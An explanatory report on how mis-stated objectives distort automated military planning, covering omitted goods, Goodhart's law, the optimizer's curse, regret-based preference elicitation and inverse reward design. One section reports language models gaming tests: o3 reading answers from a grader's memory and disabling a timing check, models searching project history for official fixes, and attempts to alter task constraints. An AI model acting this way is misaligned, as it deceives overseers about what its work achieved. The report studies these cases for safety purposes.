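In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let a car merge from a slip road, which slowed the main road slightly. Larger ones kept the car on the slip road so that the many cars on the main road never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the waiting car was stuck. In four of the nine cases, behaviour changed suddenly as capability increased, so good behaviour from one version of a planner is limited evidence about a more capable version with the same objective.

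### Why unmentioned goods fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission does serious harm. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a higher level of any of them is better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible:

*C*(*s*₁, …, *s*_L) ≤ 0

*C* also rises with every attribute, so all of them use up the same limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum level. The machine receives an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and it keeps changing the world to raise its score on that objective until the score can't go any higher.

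Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. Suppose some of an unmentioned attribute were left. The machine could give up a little of it and spend the freed resource on an attribute the objective mentions. That would raise the score, so the state was not final. Even a machine with no hostility to the unmentioned attribute will trade the last of it for any gain, however small, because the attribute adds nothing to the score.

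A second theorem gives the conditions under which reaching the minimum is a disaster. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set.) The second is that an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes the objective mentions or how the machine searches. Diminishing returns make the first condition likely, since each extra unit of a mentioned attribute is then worth less than the last but requires giving up at least as much of the other attributes.

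Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. With every level at 5, the total value is 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each while the other two fall. Even if the other two stop at zero, the total drops to 14.1.

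### Twelve hours of drone time

The same thing can happen with a battalion's drones. Suppose it has twelve hours of flying time to divide between the bridge, an exposed flank and the supply road. The first hour over each place is the most useful, so let the true value be the sum of the square roots of the hours:

true value = √bridge + √flank + √road

The translator forgets to include the road, so the planner's score is √bridge + √flank. The planner starts to improve the staff's draft plan, which puts two hours over the bridge, two over the flank and eight over the road.

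| Bridge, flank, road | Planner's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Up to the second row, the planner's changes raise both its score and the plan's true value, because the draft spent too much time on the road. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Most of the loss comes at the end, when taking the last two hours from the road adds 0.43 to the planner's score and removes 1.41 from the part the planner doesn't count. A commander who liked the result of a short search might reasonably order a longer one and get a worse plan than the draft.

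In this example the final plan is worth 18 per cent less than the best one, which is a moderate loss. The loss would be much larger if an ambush on the unwatched road could stop the whole operation. Multiplying the hours would then describe the value better than adding their square roots, because the three goods would depend on each other. With multiplication, the four plans would be worth 32, 64, 50 and 0.

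This result depends on the road and the bridge sharing the same drones. If a separate police unit guarded the road with drones that couldn't reach the bridge, the planner would have no reason to move them and leave the road unwatched. In a battle, many of the things a commander values depend on the same troops, time and ammunition. A translator who can't list all of those things can still ask which resources the plan uses and what else depends on them.

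### Objectives that mention everything

The theorem applies only to objectives that leave out an attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth (2026), who finds the result insightful but points out that an objective can depend on every attribute and still be too simple.

The drone example suggests that giving a factor a rough weight is much better than omitting it, provided the weight isn't far too small. If the translator gives the road half its correct weight, the planner's highest-scoring plan spends about 1.3 hours over the road and 5.3 over each of the other places. The plan's true value is 5.77, only 4 per cent below the best possible. With a tenth of the correct weight, the road gets about four minutes, which is hardly better than omitting it.

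Cross and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about a different kind of error. They assume training guarantees that a machine's values match human values in all but a small share of possible states. If people consider no state perfect, this guarantee rules out catastrophe only when it allows no errors. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A machine that rates the other three settings correctly but rates the crash highest will choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and one such error can still cause a crash.

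This theorem proves that a disastrous error is possible but does not show that it is likely. Most single errors would do no harm, because a harmful one has to raise a terrible state's score above that of every good state. Still, a planner searches for the highest score, so it will find an overrated state if it can reach one. An automated military planner may choose among far more than 1,024 plans, and nobody can check the score it gives each one.

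### Goodhart's law

Social scientists know a more general form of this problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the usual wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen through dishonesty, as when officers inflate a body count, but the drone planner reported every number correctly and its recommendation was still wrong.

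The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that early in training, outputs that score well usually are good. As the program optimises harder, it moves towards unusual outputs, for which the score no longer tracks quality. The measure was reliable only for the kind of output people had when they chose it. Similarly, a staff may know from past operations that hours of drone cover over a bridge correlate with success. But the commanders of those operations also watched their supply roads, so the records contain no plans like the one in the table's last row.

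Checking the correlation between the stated score and the true value may give false reassurance. Pan and colleagues found that this correlation was usually positive for their faulty rewards, and often strongly so, even where optimising them did harm. Only the traffic simulation that rewarded speed had a negative correlation.

### Choosing the best of many scores

A plan can also win because of an estimation error unrelated to what the objective includes. Suppose three plans are equally good, and the staff's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed (bell-shaped) error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each estimate is unbiased, but the planner recommends the plan with the highest estimate, which is on average 0.85 units too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows with the number of plans. With 100 equally good plans, the recommended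 one looks on average about 2.5 units better than it is.

The effect is smaller when one plan is clearly better, because luck then has less influence on the choice. With true values one unit apart, the planner picks the best of three plans 73 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. With values two units apart, it picks the best plan 92 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.21 on average. These numbers come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

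For military plans, the estimate often comes from simulated battles. Suppose 100 plans each have a true chance of 0.75 of holding the bridge, and the planner simulates each one 100 times. The standard error is about 0.043, so the highest estimate will be about 0.75 + 2.5 × 0.043 = 0.86. A commander who had asked for at least 0.80 would receive a plan that seems to pass easily, although none of the 100 meets the requirement. Simulating that plan again would give an estimate of about 0.75, but it wouldn't correct an error that every simulation shares, such as an enemy who never counterattacks.

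Generating more plans does help when the plans really differ. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, the best of 100 scores about 3.5 units above the average plan, and half of that lead is real. But the errors also have to be well behaved. Suppose one plan in a hundred triggers a bug in the simulator that gives it a perfect score, however good or bad it is:

| Plans generated | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Average true value of the recommended plan |
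|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.58 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.07 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.10 |

With 300 plans, the recommended plan is hardly better than one drawn at random, whose average value is 0. Systems in one of the Air Force's DASH experiments produced about that many solutions per problem, so even a rare fault in their scoring would matter a great deal. A staff that wants ten times as many courses of action should therefore expect to devote more resources to scoring them.

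Majka and El-Mhamdi study the same difference in general terms. A light-tailed error, such as a normally distributed one, is almost never huge, while a heavy-tailed error is huge more often, as when a bug occasionally awards a perfect score. They show that with a heavy-tailed error, optimising the measure too hard can damage the goal.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers studied omissions in contracts long before anyone wrote a reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's objective to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, or because a court couldn't verify some of the terms. They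 may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, as a commander does when leaving the method open.

Contracts with gaps still work because the written words are only part of the agreement. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract pays by the box and doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. A robot that is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things has no such reason to avoid the vase, so it knocks it over.

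A longer list of rules would not fully solve this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, breaking the vase may be right, unless the vase is sacred to those people. The worker judges what her community would condemn in that situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine will need some way to read and predict such judgements.

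A subordinate officer interpreting a commander's intent has the same kind of help from law, doctrine, training and the opinion of other officers. These fill gaps in the order, though imperfectly, as Shattuck's battalion commanders found. A planner with an explicit objective has this help only if someone has built it into the model, the constraints or the score.

The economics of contracts also suggests that more precise measurement can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmstrom and Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than paying them by their pupils' test scores. Teachers paid by test scores will spend time on test preparation that they should have spent on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Likewise, a staff that can count enemy losses accurately but has no measure of civilian safety may get a better plan if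 it gives the losses a low weight in the objective or leaves them out.

Another remedy in this literature is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. For a battalion's planner, this would mean scoring the plan by the brigade's results, which are harder to predict than the battalion's own.

### Whether language models supply the missing norms

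Language models suggest an obvious reply to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who wrote before such models were widely used. The models are trained on text in which people say what is rude, dangerous or illegal in a great many situations. If a commander asks a current model to plan how to move boxes past a vase, the plan will probably include avoiding the vase. The model could also list many of the things that an intent leaves unwritten.

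Lawyers have begun to consider a similar use of language models. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) discusses asking models what a contract's missing terms should be, and notes that lawyers will disagree about what to do when the models give different answers. Some might fall back on older doctrines such as good faith. A military staff has a simpler option, which is to ask the commander when the models disagree.

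Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee acting on it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found clear examples in o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program. The model instead wrote one that found the correct answer in the grader's memory and disabled the timing check. When METR asked it ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

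Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that on one task the model cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt and 95 per cent when the prompt also asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the increase may be due to chance. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

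These are some of the worst results, and METR's figures vary widely between tasks. Across one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs. In another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program, it cheated in about 30 per cent. The second set was also harder, so access to the scoring program may not explain all of the difference. METR also thought it had probably missed some cases of cheating.

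Some later models did much better on other tests. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded cheating rates of zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes a rate of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. It treats the difference between the two DeepSeek models as suggestive evidence about the effect of that training in one model family, and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

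A model that exploits no loopholes in one test may also still exploit them in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tested tried to find the answer to a programming problem instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix, even though the researchers had tried to block such routes beforehand. Most attempts came on the hardest problems, and the study did not include OpenAI's GPT models.

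Faults in a reward can also influence a model without deliberate cheating. MIRI recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several of OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins. A reward model, the program that scored answers during training, had given slightly more credit to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. A slight preference for frontal attacks would be much harder to spot in a course of action than goblins are in an answer.

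Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming tasks and games, and none from military planning. A model that drafts a plan from an order, without seeing a score, has little opportunity to exploit one. It may well be good at suggesting unwritten limits for a translator to consider. The risk is greater when an agent revises its plan after each simulation and can see or edit the files that define success. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on the harder versions. In the bridge example, the equivalent would be redrawing the boundary around the village so that the artillery could fire into it.

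## Checking and correcting the objective with the commander

Commanders can catch many of these errors before a plan becomes an order if the staff presents the objective in a form they can judge. A sensible sequence is to restate the objective, show plans with different trade-offs, vary the weights, ask the commander the question most likely to change the choice, and start again when the situation changes.

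### Restating the objective

After receiving an order, a subordinate often gives the commander a backbrief, an explanation of how he means to carry it out. A staff officer can do the same for a planner before the search starts. For the objective that combined a usable bridge with a limit on losses, the backbrief might run:

"The planner will look for the plan with the best chance of holding a usable bridge at 06:00. It will reject any plan that fires into the village or has more than a one-in-ten chance of leaving you fewer than 420 soldiers."

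This is accurate, but a commander could approve it without noticing that, within the limit on losses, the planner will accept any number of extra casualties for a slightly better chance at the bridge. The officer should point this out and also name what the objective omits, such as the ammunition remaining at dawn.

Reading a specification and approving it is harder than it looks. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a set of rules in temporal logic. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could follow the rules. A commander has a similar task, because he has to judge every plan the objective might allow.

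Participants got 45 per cent of the answers right on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. They tended to approve the rules, and were mostly right about valid rules but mostly wrong about rules that allowed a defeat. Putting the rules into English made no significant difference. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues looked for earlier evidence and found 25 papers claiming that people could interpret such specifications, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

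The rules had between 17 and 49 symbols, and the English version followed the formula piece by piece, so a well-written paragraph should be easier to judge. The tendency to approve is still a problem for any backbrief that ends with "Is that right?" and for Bayat and colleagues' system, which turns each formula back into English for the user to confirm. The officer could instead describe the worst plan the objective allows and ask whether the commander would accept it.

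### Plans that differ in what they sacrifice

A single plan tells a commander little about the trade-off behind it. In the Risk user study, players rated a planner that ignored their intent about the same as one that worked against it. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a planner that explains its choice by comparing it with the plans it turned down. For plan B, the attack from both banks, the explanation would go roughly like this:

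"The planner rejected a frontal assault because the gain is not worth the losses. The assault would raise the chance of holding the bridge from 0.75 to 0.90, but it would lower the share of the force kept from 0.85 to 0.60 and the chance of a usable bridge from 0.90 to 0.50."

The program finds the alternatives by requiring at least a set improvement in one measure at a time and searching for the best plan that meets each requirement. The commander therefore sees at most one alternative per measure, even when there are thousands of undominated plans.

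Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations with a simulated robot that had to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas of a building. Participants had to decide whether the robot's route was the best available for a given set of preferences. Those who saw the explanations judged significantly better and were more confident. However, the participants already knew which preferences to check against, while a commander may still be working out his own.

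The explanation also covers only the measures in the objective. If the translator had left out the bridge's condition, the comparison would cover only the chance of holding the bridge and the share of the force kept. The program also draws each plan, and the drawing may be the better safeguard here, because an officer who sees artillery aimed at the bridge is likely to object.

Shaikh and colleagues at Brigham Young University built an interface that lets users look for alternatives themselves by mixing "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" like paint. Each time the user drags a word onto the mixture, that word's share grows. Two drags of "quickly" and one of "stealthily" give them shares of two-thirds and one-third, and the map highlights the matching path. A second version has three sliders, and moving one adjusts the other two so that the total stays the same. In a third version, the user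 draws a route through chosen points and the program scores it on the same measures.

Drawing a route is probably the most useful of the three for checking an objective. If the officer draws a route he likes and the program gives it a poor score, either the objective leaves something out or he has overlooked something. Shaikh and colleagues compared the versions only subjectively, and thought that people without training in robotics could plan with the palette.

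### Varying the weights

Suppose the translator still has only two measures, the chance of holding the bridge and the share of the force kept, and the commander can say only that *w*, the weight on holding the bridge, is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The staff can then ask how much each plan could lose compared with the best plan for the true weight:

shortfall of a plan at *w* = (best score at *w*) − (the plan's score at *w*)

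Decision theorists call this shortfall regret. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Shortfall | Score at *w* = 0.7 | Shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frontal assault | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B: attack from both banks | 0.80 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C: wait | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

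B is the safer choice because it can fall short of the best score by at most 0.03. The staff needs to check only the two ends of the range of *w*. Each plan's score is a straight line in *w*, and the best score at each *w* is the highest of these lines, which makes it a convex curve. The gap between the best score and any one plan's score is therefore always largest at one end of the range.

The rule can also choose a plan that no weighted sum would. Plan D, with a 0.82 chance of holding the bridge and 0.70 of the force kept, never has the highest score. For weights between 0.5 and 0.7, its largest shortfall is 0.04, slightly larger than B's. If the commander is less sure and the range widens to 0.4 to 0.85, D's largest shortfall is about 0.06, compared with 0.09 for both A and B. D is a reasonable compromise for a commander who doesn't know what weight to use.

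One weakness of regret is that it compares shortfalls under different weights, where the same difference in score represents different losses. At *w* = 0.5, A's shortfall of 0.05 is equivalent to losing 0.05/0.5 = 10 per cent of the force. At *w* = 0.7, B's shortfall of 0.03 is equivalent to losing 0.03/0.3, which is also 10 per cent. A and B are therefore tied at 60 soldiers each. In terms of the chance of holding the bridge, A's shortfall is equivalent to 10 percentage points and B's to about 4. B is no riskier than A on either measure, but its lead is less solid than the table suggests.

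### The question that would change the choice

To break the tie, the staff would do better to ask the commander whether the brigade has to use the bridge afterwards than to press for a more exact *w*. A more exact *w* would help little, because A and B score almost the same near the crossover at 0.625, so a wrong choice there would barely lower the score.

If the brigade needs to use the bridge, the first measure becomes the chance that the bridge is both held and usable, which is 0.45 for A and 0.675 for B. B now beats A on both measures, so no weight favours A. B also beats waiting whenever *w* is above about 0.21, so this one answer settles the choice for the commander's whole range of weights. If the brigade only wants to deny the bridge to the enemy, *w* matters again, but choosing B still lowers the score by at most 0.03. Choosing A for a brigade that needs the bridge would lower it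 by about 0.23 at *w* = 0.7.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) supports this way of choosing questions. In randomly generated planning problems, the program asked about the rewards that mattered most to its current recommendation. These questions almost eliminated regret while leaving much uncertainty about the rewards. Questions that halved the largest remaining uncertainty about a reward reduced regret more slowly. A commander may therefore need to answer only a few questions, even if the staff never learns most of his preferences.

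The result holds only for the plans under consideration. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines regret relative to a menu of available options, so a new option can change the regret of all the others. Suppose a new plan gives the battalion a 0.95 chance of holding the bridge with 0.75 of the force kept. On the original two measures, B's largest shortfall rises from 0.03 to 0.11. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the same point about heart transplant policies. A regret bound for one set of policies generally doesn't transfer to another, but a good estimate of the weights does. A staff with one decision to make should reduce regret, while a staff that will use the same objective for months has more reason to learn the weights.

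### Revising the objective during the operation

*When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018), a follow-up to the palette, considers when a program should bring the user back into the decision. The robot can propose a new path at regular intervals, when its current path has drifted from the mixture the user chose, or when a better path appears on the other side of an obstacle. The user can also stop the robot at any time. A new path takes less than two seconds to compute.

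The program detects drift by converting a path's costs into a colour and comparing it with the colour of the user's mixture. If an enemy moves next to a path that was supposed to be stealthy, the path's colour changes and the program prompts the user. It cannot detect when the user should want a different mixture. In the bridge example, the program would react to enemy reinforcements but not to the news that the brigade has found another crossing. To cover such a change, the staff would have to attach a trigger to the purpose, such as a message from the brigade changing its route.

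*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues at MIT, tested what happens when operators can change the objective during a mission. The 30 participants were students and researchers with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. Each supervised two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft, which had to search an area, track what they found and destroy hostile targets when the rules allowed it. The planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept or change. The operator also had to identify targets and approve every missile launch.

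The objective had five quantities: area covered, search tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel saved. Ten operators worked with a fixed objective, ten could select one quantity at a time as the top priority, and ten could select any combination. Selected quantities had a weight of 1 and unselected ones 0.05, except for hostile targets destroyed, which had a weight of 0 when unselected. The researchers only let operators turn priorities on or off because people who set a number tend to stay too close to their starting number.

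Everyone flew two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, for example from searching without attacking to destroying all hostile targets.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Area searched, targets found, tracked and destroyed | No significant difference between the three groups |
| Targets found in the first five minutes of the changing mission | Highest with a single priority |
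| Correct reclassification of targets after new intelligence | Higher in both groups that could change the objective |
| Time spent busy, and self-rated workload | No significant difference |
| Changes to the objective | 28.3 on average with a single priority, 12.4 with combinations |
| Self-rated performance and confidence | Highest with combinations |
| Satisfaction with the planner's schedules | No significant difference |

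Giving operators control over the weights made them more aware of the situation without adding to their measured workload, but it did not improve the missions overall. The five quantities closely matched the measures the researchers used to judge the operators, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice if an objective left something out.

Three of the ten operators who could pick only one priority destroyed a hostile target when the rules forbade it, and none of the other 20 did. In his master's thesis on the experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), Clare attributes the violations to the single-priority interface. The later paper also considers inexperience and poor training. If three violators were spread at random among the 30 operators, all three would land in the same group about 9 per cent of the time, so the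 interface is a plausible but unproven cause.

The planner attacked only after the operator had selected attack as a priority and then approved the launch. Both safeguards depended on the same busy operator remembering the current rules of engagement. A constraint that changed automatically with those rules would have blocked the attacks whatever the operator had selected.

Clare and colleagues also review an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions without time pressure, with instructions to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors. The other plans may therefore have been worse, or the instructions may have left out things a sensible planner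 should want. The experiment can't show which, because it had only six participants and no independent standard for judging the plans.

### Learning the objective from choices and demonstrations

A program can also infer the weights from what a commander does. In preference learning, he repeatedly chooses between two plans, and the program looks for the objective that best explains his choices. A common model is

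P(he chooses B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*J*(B) − *J*(A)]))

where *J* is his true objective and *β* measures how consistently he follows it. With *β* = 0 he chooses at random, and with a very large *β* he always picks the better plan.

Suppose *β* is 20 and the commander chooses B over A on the original two measures. If *w* is 0.5, B is better by 0.05 and he would choose it 73 per cent of the time. If *w* is 0.7, A is better by 0.03 and he would still choose B 35 per cent of the time. His answer roughly doubles the odds that *w* is 0.5 rather than 0.7, which is only weak evidence. The program needs several such answers or pairs of plans that differ more.

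The model assumes that the commander has a stable objective and that his mistakes are random. Both assumptions are doubtful when he is tired and has just lost a company. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that human feedback may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context, and proposes that a program learn more cautiously from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

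Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective from demonstrations, such as the plans a commander chose in past exercises. A standard version assumes that the probability of his choosing a plan is proportional to exp(score), so he usually picks one near the best. The method takes none of his time, but the program needs data on the options he had. Suppose he once ordered a frontal assault because he had no boats. If the data don't show that boats were unavailable, the program will infer that he cares little about casualties.

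Corrections from both methods last longer than feedback on a single plan. The comments in COA-GPT's feedback rounds were about where to send particular units, so they are of no use for the next mission. A better estimate of the commander's weights can also improve later plans, as long as his priorities stay the same.

### Inverse reward design

A staff that has already written an objective can treat it as evidence about what the commander wants, in the same way as a choice or a demonstration. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer writes a reward that works well in the situations she has in mind. The written reward therefore reveals a good deal about those situations and very little about others. In symbols,

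P(written | true, *M*) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

where *M* is the set of situations she had in mind and *V* is the average true score of the plans that the written objective would produce in *M*. The constant *β* measures how good she is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | written, *M*) ∝ P(written | true, *M*) × P(true)

To calculate this exactly, the program would have to solve the planning problem for every objective the designer could have written instead, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one, they run the planner in *M* with the written objective and treat its behaviour as an expert's demonstration.

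The program can interpret a written objective much as people interpret language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all." Similarly, the program estimates what the designer would have written if she had wanted something else. If she would have written the same objective, the program shouldn't treat the wording as conclusive evidence of what she wants.

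In the bridge example, suppose the staff tested its two-measure objective on past operations in which nobody shelled the bridge. In all of them, an objective that ignores the bridge's condition and one that requires a usable bridge would have led to the same plans. The program should therefore treat both objectives as about equally likely. At *w* = 0.7, plan A scores 0.81 under the first and 0.50 under the second, while plan B scores 0.78 and 0.73. A planner that compares worst cases picks B, even though A scores higher under the staff's objective.

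Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world of grass, dirt and targets. The designer's reward favoured reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Lava, which the designer had not considered, covered 5 per cent of the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through it. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava sensor and only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch into grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The other did worse because inverse reward design had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned on the sorted map, which is harder than when the designer's reward is itself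 such a sum.

The classification result matters for automated military planners, which often work with a few fixed categories. If the program records a bridge only as "held" or "not held", none of its candidate objectives can depend on damage, and inference cannot produce one that does. The method also needs a record of the situations the staff tested, which few staffs would think to keep. It assumes that the designer's errors are random, but officers with the same training may well forget the same thing.

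The robot's caution also applied to everything unfamiliar, so it would have avoided a huge pot of gold as well as lava. A military planner built the same way might refuse an undefended crossing because no test case contained one. Another difficulty is that worst-case planning depends on where each candidate objective puts its zero. The best results came from setting the zero at the average behaviour in the training maps.

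Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better than caution alone. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea with a system that asks the designer to choose between candidate rewards and learns from each choice. In the bridge example, the question would again be whether the brigade needs to use the bridge, but in principle the program could generate it without a staff officer's help.

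### Criteria that both generate and judge plans

*Domain-Specific Criteria to Direct and Evaluate Planning Systems* (Gil, Hoffman and Tate, 1994) presented grading a plan with the criteria that produced it as an advantage. The paper came from a planning initiative funded by ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and proposed connecting O-Plan2, a program that generated plans for evacuating civilians, with EXPECT, a program that evaluated them.

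Time pressure left human staffs with crude choices, typically a conservative plan, one that used massive force, and one that used little force in the hope that it would be enough. If the planner were given information about how the staff would rate its plans, it could search for options in between. The evaluator could also give feedback on what to improve, which might be that the airlift had to finish a day earlier or that the plan should use a bigger airport.

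The official checklist for comparing plans had 39 elements, of which Gil and colleagues considered 23 relevant to most evacuations. They worked out the logistics evaluation in detail, using five factors: airports, seaports, support personnel, completion date and lines of communication. If the evaluator recommends a bigger airport that evacuees can reach only by crossing a hostile city, the airport score goes up, but none of the five factors measures the danger on the road. The full checklist includes whether the airfields are close to the evacuation areas, so a human using it might catch the problem.

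If the planner picks the plan with the highest *J*, and the evaluator also grades plans by *J*, the chosen plan will always get the top grade. This is true whether *J* captures the commander's intent perfectly or leaves out the bridge's condition, so the grade provides no evidence about which is the case. Grading by *J* can reveal a faulty search, because a plan that someone else drew up might score higher, but it can't reveal a faulty objective.

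Current systems only partly avoid this. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner with two main components. The first scores routes on how well they fit the commander's intent and avoid threats, then passes the best few to the second, which simulates them and estimates success, losses and time. A later stage checks the plan against rules. The simulation can expose a route that only looked safe. However, if the first component interprets the intent wrongly, it may discard the right route before the second can simulate it. The simulation will also repeat the mistake if its definition of success comes from the same interpretation of the order.

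### The blind comparison of CADET's plans

Independent judging is the obvious remedy, and the test of CADET, the Army planning aid, shows how to organise it. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* describes how the researchers took unusual care to hide who had written each plan. For each of five attacks, they had one plan from a human staff and one from CADET, both laid out as a large table of units and times. They made two versions of each plan. One looked computer-made, with uniform terms and no spelling mistakes, and the other looked handmade, with a few typical errors and inconsistent abbreviations.

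This gave 20 packages. Nine officers, two of them recently retired, graded four packages each and never saw two from the same attack. They graded each plan for correctness and feasibility, for completeness, and against the plans they usually saw. A score of 5 out of 10 meant typical quality, so the judges considered both CADET's plans, which averaged 4.2, and the staffs' plans, which averaged 4.4, slightly worse than normal.

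The test was too small to show that the human plans and CADET's were equally good. Nine judges each graded four packages, giving 36 gradings, or about 18 of each kind. With a standard deviation of 2, the human plans could plausibly have been up to 1.5 points better, or CADET's up to 1.1 points better. A retired officer had also edited CADET's tables, although he changed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries.

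The appearance of the plans may have affected their grades more than their origin did. Human plans averaged 3.9 when they looked handmade, which implies that the same plans averaged about 5 when they looked computer-made. The researchers concluded that there was no bias against a computerised look. The judges may even have preferred it, though with so few gradings the difference could be chance. Some judges, however, disliked CADET's very detailed tables because they assumed that staff officers had wasted hours on them.

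In a second experiment, at Fort Leavenworth, one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used CADET with other aids. The second team was much faster and produced plans of similar quality. Only one team used each method, so a difference between the officers could have hidden a difference between the tools.

None of the three grades measured whether a plan fitted the commander's intent. The judges had the sketch and the statement of the course of action, but they were not the commanders who had set the missions. They could recognise an attack that would fail. They might also have recognised one that would succeed without achieving what the commander wanted, but nobody asked them to assess that.

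### Time pressure and over-trust

These checks take time, and a commander under pressure may not know his own preferences well enough to answer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this specification uncertainty. Its model assumes that people could write down their preferences given enough time, but are unsure which specification is right when they have almost no time. If a commander has one minute and a staff officer demands a value for *w*, the number he gives may not mean much. It would be better to accept a range such as 0.5 to 0.7 and use the minute to ask whether the brigade needs the bridge.

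The staff can do some of the work in advance. CADET produced a plan in about 20 seconds, and its users then typically spent 5 to 30 minutes reviewing and changing it. While the planner runs, officers could prepare the alternatives and work out which questions have answers that would change the recommendation, so that the commander sees only those questions.

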